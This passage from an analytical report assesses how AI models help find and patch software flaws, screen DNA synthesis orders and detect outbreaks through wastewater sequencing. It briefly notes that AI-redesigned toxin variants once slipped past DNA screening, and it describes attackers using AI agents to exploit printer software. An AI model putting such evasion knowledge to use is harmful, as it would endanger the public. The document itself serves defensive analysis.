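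Google gives more evidence on patching than Cisco or Microsoft. In Collinear's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber repaired 47.2% of the flaws on the first attempt, almost the same share as a leading frontier model that costs significantly more. Both models failed on more than half of the flaws, so a person still has to check the repairs. Google also says its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct repairs from this model as from the best commercial models, which are much larger. It gives no totals, so both counts could be small.

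A comparison involving the model's predecessor comes closest to isolating the effect of specialization. Google searched for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with two versions of the same model. ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) reports that the security version found 55 confirmed flaws, while the general version found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Specialization therefore raised the number of flaws found by about 17%. Most of the skill seems to have come from the general model, which supports the earlier worry that security training alone can't replace general ability. Still, the security version found 10 flaws that no other model in the test did, and a single additional flaw can matter a great deal in a browser used by billions of people.

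Cisco's and Google's results differ partly because they started with different models. The small IBM models Cisco used could barely do its task before training, so they had much more room to improve than a Gemini model that could already find flaws.

### Mythos and cheaper models on one type of flaw

In August 2026, Semgrep ran a broader comparison that included Mythos. It used a type of flaw in which a website lets users open other people's records, for example by changing an account number in a web address. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports, among others, these results:

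| Model | Precision | Share of flaws found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | $9.38 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.5% | 21.8% | $8.62 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

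Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws, fewer than several cheaper models did. This is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because Semgrep tested it differently. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many types of flaw at once, which leaves less effort for finding this type. Semgrep also used a different method to match that product's findings to the confirmed flaws.

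A model's price was a poor guide to how many flaws it found. GPT-5.6 Luna found more than GPT-5.6 Sol for about a third of the cost, although Claude Opus 5, the most expensive model in the table, found the most. If each run of DeepSeek V4 Flash had an independent 6.7% chance of finding each flaw, ten runs would cost $1.70 and find about 50% of the flaws, more than one run of Claude Opus 5 found. But the runs would much more likely find many of the same flaws, though Semgrep didn't test this.

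The scaffold made the largest difference. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. Semgrep's commercial scaffold reached 72.2%, nearly double the best result of any model without one. Semgrep acknowledges its interest in that result and kept its product out of the main ranking. The finding is consistent with Fort's view that the system matters more than the model, but both come from companies that sell such systems.

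### Results on curl and Firefox

Real software is a test that nobody can prepare for, because its remaining flaws are unknown. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is a particularly hard case because experts had audited it thoroughly and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

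After curl's developers fixed that flaw, AISLE scanned the new version and, by its own account, found six more, each of which received an entry in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities. Mythos had therefore missed at least six flaws that existing technology could find. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because AISLE had been working on curl since 2025 and neither side has published how much computing power it used.

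It also doesn't show that small models are enough. AISLE's production system uses many models, including Anthropic's, and Fort says the best model varies by task. AISLE's wider record is impressive, with more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. But that record comes from a large system that includes frontier models and human expertise, whereas the tests on isolated code used single cheap models, so results from one aren't evidence for the other.

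Mythos had much better results on Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, far more than in a normal month, and credited 271 of them to Mythos. Firefox is bigger and does many more things than curl, so it probably had more flaws left to find. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

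Epoch AI also found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It warns that spending on the search also rose sharply, partly because Anthropic gave credits to Project Glasswing's members, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Epoch AI is therefore unsure how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the clearer improvements are in triage, since Mythos raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

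If that is right, the frontier model's main advantage is in the stage where AISLE's cheap models and Antares-1B did worst. Fewer false alarms would greatly help a team like Firefox's, which has to check every report before it changes the browser. To find out how many of the 271 fixes required Mythos, someone would have to run cheaper models on the pre-April version of Firefox with the same budget, then count the flaws they found and the hours people spent checking their alarms.

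## Whether finding more software flaws makes systems safer

Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws in a month because it has its own security team and can send updates straight to Firefox users. Elsewhere, months can pass between finding a flaw and securing the last vulnerable machine. If repairs are slow enough, a better search tool may mostly add to the flaws that are known but not yet fixed.

### From discovery to an installed repair

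Once someone has found a flaw, it can wait at several points:

1. Triage and patching. Researchers who report a flaw often give the company 90 days for this before they publish the details.
2. Release. The company tests the repair and ships it, sometimes on a fixed schedule. Microsoft releases updates monthly and Oracle releases its main ones quarterly.
3. Passing it on. Many products contain other people's code. Distributors of the Linux operating system, such as Debian and Ubuntu, have to add each repair to their own versions.
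4. Installation. A hospital or factory has to install the update, often after testing it and finding a time when it can switch the machine off.

The first two steps can be slow even at rich companies. The Zero Day Initiative buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. Mosk looked at the flaws it had reported to the companies that later got Mythos. Before they had Mythos, those companies released a fix within 90 days for only 28% of the flaws.

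Releasing a fix protects people who install it but puts those who don't at greater risk than before. Attackers previously had to find the flaw themselves, but after the release they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this process as a queue. Actionable findings, meaning real flaws that someone should repair, join the queue, and staff remove them at a limited rate. If a company currently gets *a* actionable findings a month, AI multiplies that number by *k*, and staff can repair *μ* a month, then an overloaded company's backlog grows by

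*ka* − *μ*

flaws a month. The critical speed-up, above which the backlog grows, is *μ*/*a*.

Suppose a company can repair 50 flaws a month and currently finds 10, so its critical speed-up is 5. If a new tool multiplies its findings by 8, it will find 80 flaws a month, and the backlog will at first grow by 30 a month.

The backlog grows more slowly as the company runs out of old flaws to find. Suppose its software contains 1,000 flaws and its developers add 10 a month. The backlog peaks at about 95 flaws after seven months and is gone after about 16 months. In the long run, the company can't find flaws faster than its developers create them, however good the tool is. The backlog becomes permanent only if developers create flaws faster than staff can repair them, which could happen if AI also helps developers write much more code.

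Even a temporary backlog can do harm. In Faghani's model, overloaded staff get worse at choosing what to repair first, so they fix trivial flaws before dangerous ones. Attackers with AI also need less time to write an exploit. If a repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 40, the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 20 days, the exposure doubles to 40.

Faghani's measure of staff overload counts only actionable findings, but staff also have to check false alarms. It therefore understates the burden of tools that raise many false alarms, including some small AI models.

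#### Faster repair and segmentation

Faghani also simulated intrusions in a network of 260 systems, a few of which had many connections. With discovery sped up by a factor of 8, the simulation compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which weakened the connections an intruder could use by 60%:

| Intervention | Backlog | Risk | Size of the spread | Steps until serious compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
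| Double repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 2.41 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 2.38 |

Lower numbers are better in the first three columns, and higher ones in the last. Faster repair did better than segmentation on all four measures, although Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread more effectively than faster repair alone in networks with such hubs. The spread was 0.838 without any intervention. Segmentation reduced it by about 6% and faster repair by 30%. Using both gave the lowest risk, but only slightly lower than faster repair alone.

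This doesn't mean a real company should neglect segmentation. Doubling one quantity and cutting another by 60% are arbitrary changes that may not cost the same. Nobody in the simulation cleans up compromised systems, so segmentation can slow intruders but can't give defenders time to remove them. The simulated company was also losing badly from the start. In every row, intruders took over a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within three of the 70 time steps. Faghani didn't base the numbers on data from real companies.

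The more basic problem is that, in the model, software flaws cause harm only from when the defender finds them until they are repaired. Faster discovery therefore has drawbacks but no benefits in the model, even though people usually search for flaws because attackers might find them first.

### When attackers find flaws themselves

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, include that possibility. In their model, attackers and defenders search independently, and a flaw that attackers know about attracts more attackers until someone patches it. Defenders find flaws at rate *δ* and can patch them at rate *μ*, while new flaws appear at rate *γ*. The effective patching rate is *μ* − *γ*, because some of the capacity goes to keeping up with new flaws. If the number of attackers per flaw grows at rate *κ*, the expected number of exploits before the patch is finite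 only when

min(*δ*, *μ* − *γ*) > *κ*.

The slower of discovery and patching sets the limit. If patching is slower, faster discovery can't bring the system back within the limit, and vice versa.

Their main example doubles the AI capabilities of both sides:

| | Starting point | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
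| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Before the doubling, patching is slower than discovery but still faster than the growth in attackers. After the doubling, patching is very fast, but discovery is too slow. The rates change by different factors because AI doubles only parts of them. For instance, AI doubles how quickly a flaw attracts attackers but not how quickly they leave, so their net growth rate more than triples.

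"Unbounded" refers to the average number of exploits per flaw, which has no limit because a few flaws last for a very long time and attract very many attackers. Real attackers and targets are finite in number, so the result is better read as a warning than as a forecast. It is also sensitive to how much defensive AI improves. If the factor were 2.3 instead of 2, the same formula would give about 22 exploits per flaw, fewer than at the start. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a second version, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and it has no such threshold.

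In both versions, a defender dividing a fixed total speed between discovery and patching should first cover the rate at which new flaws appear, then split the rest equally. This assumes that extra discovery speed costs as much as extra patching speed. If AI makes discovery much cheaper, the defender can buy more of it, but still has to pay people to check and ship the repairs.

Cosandal and colleagues study a system in a steady state, so they leave out the surge of old flaws that a new tool finds. Faghani's model is more useful for the first months after a company gets a better tool, and the steady-state model is more useful for the contest that follows.

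### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

AI can also speed up the repair of software flaws. DARPA, a US military research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of real open-source code and wrote patches without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

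The systems improved more at finding flaws than at patching them. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The share of planted flaws they found rose from 37% to 86%, while the share of discovered flaws they patched rose from 68% to 80%. Individual teams did worse than the group. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their fourth-placed system found 28 flaws, including some real ones, and patched 14.

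The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and provided patches for 11. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language in which memory-handling mistakes are common.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or a judgment about someone else's report, so DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing, including $82,000 on language models. That total is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single team would need less, because the seven teams often did the same work. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

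#### Models and conventional tools

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed how the systems worked and compared their results with fuzzing, a conventional method that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Some of the researchers had competed or helped run the competition. Under good laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

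The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, a result Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models. A model can infer, for example, that a program only reaches the faulty code after opening a correctly formatted PDF. In 15 of the 22 cases, however, the system was given the recent code change to examine. As in the earlier tests on isolated functions, this meant searching less code than the whole program.

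Most teams combined the two methods. Trail of Bits' second-placed system used fuzzing and mid-priced models, and broke the work into small steps instead of relying on the most capable reasoning models. Its result supports the view that cheap models with a good scaffold can do much of the work. Reliability also mattered, since the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final and the winner gained much of its lead after that.

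The competition provides much less evidence about models trained for security. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, the rules allowed teams to run their own fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues found that only the winning team did so, to help select relevant code for its patches. The other teams thought paying for frontier models was a safer use of their time than collecting data and training a model with uncertain results.

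#### Patches that only look right

Zhang and colleagues also had two AI agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write patches for the planted flaws. They gave the agents the input that triggered each flaw and tested the patches automatically. Two human reviewers then checked the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

Some of these patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, leaving the faulty logic in place. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. The reviewers needed two person-weeks to check about 110 patches, so an AI that writes a patch in minutes can still create a backlog for human reviewers.

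Accuracy also varied widely among the finalists. About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 32% for the third-placed team and 23% for the fourth. The competition did not measure how long anyone took to install the patches.

### What changed when large companies got Mythos

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing covers more of the steps between finding flaws and making systems safer, and it uses public records of real flaws. It uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare how much disclosures changed from October 2025 to September 2026 at 13 companies that had early access to Mythos and at 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups, any extra growth at the Glasswing companies is the effect of access.

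Their disclosures grew by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 extra flaws per company per month on top of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Mosk also reran the analysis as if access had begun a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging.

Other comparisons give smaller effects:

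| Comparison | Increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese companies | About 120% |
| The same, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

The second row adjusts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026 but not to Chinese companies. This adjustment may be too large, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. The third row covers only the first two months after launch, because some of the comparison companies may have gained access in June. Part of its difference from the first row is due to timing, since the gap with the Chinese companies also widened later.

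It is also unclear how many of the additional flaws Mythos found. The number of flaws companies credited to their own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per company per month. But reports from outside finders also rose, from about 18 to 54, and independent researchers didn't have Mythos. The companies' own teams account for only about a third of the total increase, though their actual share may be higher because the records often don't show who found a flaw.

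Some of the benefit may have reached other companies. Researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Mosk thinks they moved to code where they had less competition from Mythos.

#### Whether repairs kept up

Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed. Relative to other companies, Glasswing companies fixed flaws from the Zero Day Initiative at least as quickly as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to ship a repair after a flaw became public.

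These data contain only flaws that companies had disclosed, so they omit the undisclosed flaws that would make up a backlog. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, though Anthropic's count probably includes organizations outside his sample of 13. The results are therefore compatible with a backlog like the one Faghani describes.

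#### How much of the fall in exploitation is arithmetic

Mosk's most encouraging result is that attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws. Relative to the Chinese companies, the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. Relative to the large non-Chinese companies, the share exploited within three months fell by a similar proportion, from 1.9%. The share also fell in the other two comparisons, three months against the Chinese companies and one month against the non-Chinese ones, but those falls weren't statistically significant.

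A share can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because companies disclose more flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk's monthly figures for the Glasswing companies suggest the second explanation:

| | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | About 343 | About 675 |
| Exploited within three months | About 6.5 | About 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

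The share of flaws that attackers exploited almost halves, even though the number they exploited stays the same. Mosk estimates a larger fall of two-thirds, but a fall of half is well within his margin of error. Growth in the total number of flaws counted could therefore explain the whole fall, and Mosk himself attributes it to this dilution.

The unchanged number is partly good news, because companies disclosed hundreds of additional flaws and there is no evidence that attackers used them. But the figures are too small to show much more. Mosk's best estimate is that the number of exploited flaws fell by about a third relative to the large non-Chinese companies, though the margin of error runs from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%. Any benefit may also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of the attacks of mid-2026 before the Glasswing companies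 got Mythos.

#### What the comparison can't settle

The companies Anthropic chose are richer and have larger security teams than most organizations, so they may be better able to handle a sudden rise in the number of flaws found.

The Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group. Their government restricts what they can disclose and to whom, although Mosk found no sign that the rules changed around the launch. The first public evidence of an attack on their products also appeared later, a median of 175 days after disclosure, while for Glasswing companies it usually appeared by the day of disclosure. As a result, only eight exploited flaws in Chinese products fell within the three-month window, compared with 59 in Glasswing companies' products.

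### Released patches and installed patches

Mosk could see when companies released repairs but not when anyone installed them. Installation times matter because attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

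Some organizations take far longer than that to install a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes a US health research official, Jennifer Roberts, who said health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. She gave reporters the figure without explaining how it was measured. If it is roughly right, health care takes about 16 months to install a patch, more than twice the upper end of AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. A head start for Microsoft may then do little to protect hospitals, because open-weight models could catch up before hospitals install the patches.

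More disclosures could even hurt such a hospital for a while. Mosk found that the number of flaws in Glasswing companies' software with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Most of that code never appears in a known attack, but it makes attacks easier against anyone who hasn't updated. Automatic updates and spare machines that let staff install patches during the day might protect the hospital more than another tool for finding flaws would.

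### What this implies for narrow models

The companies without Mythos in Mosk's study still had other AI, so the results don't show that weaker models are useless for defense. On a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The large non-Chinese companies could use models like GPT-5.5, though the public versions restricted some security work. The study therefore estimates how much a frontier model adds to weaker tools. It doesn't estimate how much AI helps compared with having none, or whether a small model trained for security could have produced some of the same gain.

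Whether finding more flaws makes a system safer probably depends on how many the organization can repair. In the earlier example, a small model that multiplied the company's findings by 5 would already keep its whole repair staff busy. A frontier model that multiplied them by 8 would at first lead to no more repairs, though it could still help if the flaws it found were more dangerous or if it saved staff time by raising fewer false alarms. Microsoft can hire more people to act on the extra findings, but a town council that can repair two flaws a month gains little from either model until someone helps it with repairs.

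Narrow models could help with those repairs, for instance by ranking updates by urgency or testing whether a new version breaks a hospital's other software. These tasks are more limited in scope than finding an unknown flaw. But the rejected patches in Zhang and colleagues' test had already passed automatic checks, so a model that approves repairs would need to be compared with human reviewers before anyone relied on it.

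## What narrow models add to defense against biological attack

A software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach people. Much of the protection against a biological attack therefore has to exist beforehand or start within weeks of the attack. Narrow models could help block orders for dangerous DNA, detect outbreaks early, and design vaccines and drugs.

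### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online by sending a sequence as a text file to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and ships it. IFP, a US think tank, considers this the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals both what someone wants to make and who they are. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company usually compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, reviews the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

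#### Similarity and function

Most screening software raises an alarm if an order closely matches something in its database. This works well for natural sequences, since proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes and do similar things. But proteins with quite different sequences can also do the same thing. AI design tools can produce such proteins deliberately, and a similarity check may miss them.

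Microsoft scientists found this weakness in 2023. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they and the biochemist David Baker used AI to produce variants of one known toxin and submitted them to four synthesis companies. Nearly all the variants passed the screening.

The Microsoft team then worked with the makers of screening software on a larger test and a repair. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports the results. The test used more than 76,000 sequences derived from 72 dangerous proteins, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. Before the repair, some tools couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants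 most likely to work like the natural protein, according to the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 2023 test covered a single toxin, so the two results don't show a rise from nearly zero to 97%.

The remaining 3% is hard to interpret. The team used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work and made none of the proteins, so the variants' real behavior is unclear, as GlobalSpec notes. Some of the variants that passed might be harmless. An average over several tools can also hide a weak one, and a customer might use the company that runs it.

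Even imperfect screening can catch someone who makes several attempts. If the software misses 3% of such orders, and each miss is independent of the others, it misses two in a row about 0.1% of the time. But this helps only if the company reports the first alarm and someone follows it up.

The repair was fast for biology. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped their fixes before the *Science* paper appeared. It also argues that someone has to keep paying for updates, because a tool that passes a test today may fail against next year's design methods.

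A more lasting solution would be to predict what a protein does. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) proposed that screening tools predict the structure of each protein that a customer orders and compare it with the structures of known harmful agents. Narrow models such as AlphaFold do this kind of bounded task well.

A model that predicts function by comparing structures can recognize a new version of a known toxin, but a protein that does harm in a new way has no counterpart in the database. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls predicting such proteins a significant challenge. How dangerous a virus is can also depend on how several of its genes work together, and a model may not be able to infer this from a single gene.

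Regulators have struggled with the same change. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported in early October that the US standard was about to shift from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function, although the government had not issued the promised guidance. The White House replaced the whole framework a month later.

#### Who doesn't have to screen

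The new policy, NSTM-6, dates from November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, partly by trying to defeat it.

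NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider legislation, points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarizes other gaps that US biosecurity experts described to *Science*:

- The rules apply only in the United States.
- Orders below 50 nucleotides are exempt, which worries Kevin Esvelt of MIT.
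- Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, come under the rules only if they are new. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but doesn't require it.
- NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, without assured funding.

Customers can order DNA from abroad, so other countries' screening rules matter too. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could spread because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. A Senate bill would strengthen US rules by requiring gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office.

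These gaps limit how much a better model can add. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders, and their software detects 97% of the dangerous ones. Raising detection to 99% would help only against attackers who use those suppliers, and a careful attacker would look for one of the other 20%. Getting more suppliers to screen orders would probably prevent more harm than improving the software further.

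Small models could still help with benchtop synthesizers. NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, and allows only limited use offline. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* cites a November 2026 report in *Wired* on Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If independent tests confirm this, a manufacturer could build such a model into the synthesizer to screen jobs offline, which a frontier model on a remote server couldn't do.

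### Early warning from wastewater

If screening fails, or a pathogen comes from nature, the next defense is to detect the outbreak while it is small. Infected people shed many viruses into sewage, so one sample from a treatment plant can contain traces from a million people, including those who haven't seen a doctor.

Most wastewater programs use PCR, a laboratory test for a specific genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares it to searching a document for one word. PCR is cheap and quick, but it finds only what the test's designers chose to look for, and it can miss even a known virus. In Wisconsin in February 2026, a widely used measles test detected one strain before doctors reported the case but missed another, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

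Metagenomic sequencing instead covers whatever genetic material is in the sample. The machine produces hundreds of millions of short sequences, called reads, and software sorts them by likely origin. An analyst can then look for two kinds of warning.

One sign of an outbreak is growth. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, the proposal behind one of the main US programs, suggested tracking how common every sequence is and looking for any that grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, the number of reads from the virus grows by a factor of 3.4 each week, so weekly samples might contain 3, 10, 34 and 114 reads. An analyst can see this pattern without knowing what the virus is, though contamination or a change in the weather can also make a sequence more common for a while.

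The other warning sign is an unfamiliar sequence, which a narrow model could help detect. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (paired letters of genetic code) from wastewater. It learned to predict each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. Such a model should assign a low probability to a sequence that resembles nothing in ordinary sewage.

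Surprise is a weak signal on its own because sewage contains so many harmless microbes that nobody has described. Suppose a sample has 900 million reads, 43 of which come from a dangerous virus, and the model wrongly flags one harmless read in 10,000. The model would raise about 90,000 false alarms, so at most one flagged read in about 2,000 would come from the virus. An analyst would have to combine the model's score with other evidence, such as several reads from the same genome or growth from week to week.

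SecureBio, a nonprofit that helps run a national network called CASPER, uses software to flag a small share of reads for human review, but reviewers were having trouble keeping up as the volume grew. SecureBio (2026) reports that frontier models, with access to a database search and written criteria, now handle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. It doesn't report how often the models make mistakes. As in software security, the most capable models seem useful for triage even where simpler tools do the first search.

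#### The value and cost of sensitivity

If an outbreak grows exponentially, detecting it at a fraction 1/*k* of the previous prevalence gains

log₂(*k*) × *T* days,

where *T* is the doubling time. For a tenfold improvement, log₂(10) is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days if cases double every four days. A hundredfold improvement gains about 27 days.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated what such improvements cost. They compared the share of reads that came from each virus with the number of local infections at the time, using data from three US studies. They counted a virus as detected once it had produced 100 reads. The table gives the yearly cost of one site that would detect a new virus before it had infected 1% or 0.01% of the local population:

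| Virus and method | Infected at detection | Southern California | Northern California | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | Over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | Not tested |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | Not tested |
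| Like norovirus, untargeted | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Like norovirus, untargeted | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it infects the gut, so more of it ends up in sewage. The large differences between places probably come from both the sewers and the laboratory methods. Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull out chosen viruses before sequencing. It lowers the cost enormously, but it works only for viruses the probes match and might make an unfamiliar virus harder to find.

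The untargeted rows are therefore the relevant ones for a respiratory virus that nobody has seen before. On the Northern California figures, an extra $1.84 million a year per site would provide 27 days of warning. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes data from 27 CASPER sites. Running that many at the 0.01% level would cost about $53 million a year on the Northern California figures and $212 million on the Southern California ones. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, though a city without a site would gain little from the network until the virus reached a city with one.

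CASPER doesn't yet sequence that deeply. SecureBio's program, until recently called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports a typical depth of about a billion read pairs per sample. Scaling the estimates of Grimm and colleagues to one such sample a week suggests that CASPER would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when about 0.4% of people had caught it in Northern California, or 1.7% in Southern California. In a city of a million people, that is 4,000 to 17,000 infections. Doctors would probably notice the disease first if it made people severely ill within days, so wastewater sequencing is more valuable against a virus that spreads widely before anyone feels ill.

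#### What the networks have detected

CASPER's best-known result looks far better than these estimates. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) found 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a wastewater plant near Chicago that serves over a million people. Genetic comparison linked the measles reads to one sick child. No other cases were found, so the system apparently detected a single infection.

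One success doesn't show how often the system would succeed. SecureBio reports 21 measles detections so far, and acknowledges that measuring sensitivity would require counting the cases it missed. Another test found measles in the Chicago plant's sample from September 14 but not in those from September 7, 10 and 21. An unknown virus with 43 reads would also have been much harder to recognize than measles, which the software could look up.

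The Chicago sequencing data also came too late to help. It arrived 19 days after the sample was taken, when health officials were already dealing with the case. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows 27-fold in 19 days, but about 3.4-fold in seven days, SecureBio's fastest time so far. Cutting the delay from 19 days to seven therefore gains almost as much time as making detection ten times more sensitive. SecureBio sees a way to reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment, which it is trying to raise.

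Targeted sequencing of wastewater has detected measles before doctors did. *Sequencing-Based Detection of Measles in Wastewater* (Javornik Cregeen, Tisza and colleagues) reports finding the virus in samples taken in Houston on January 7, 2025. The city confirmed two cases less than two weeks later, according to Envirotech Online's *How sequencing-based wastewater epidemiology detected measles first*. The laboratory used a panel of probes for known viruses, so this is good evidence that sequencing can monitor familiar threats and weaker evidence that it can find new ones. PCR can cover more places. *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) describes tests at 147 US treatment plants over six months, in which 63 of 11,598 samples were positive.

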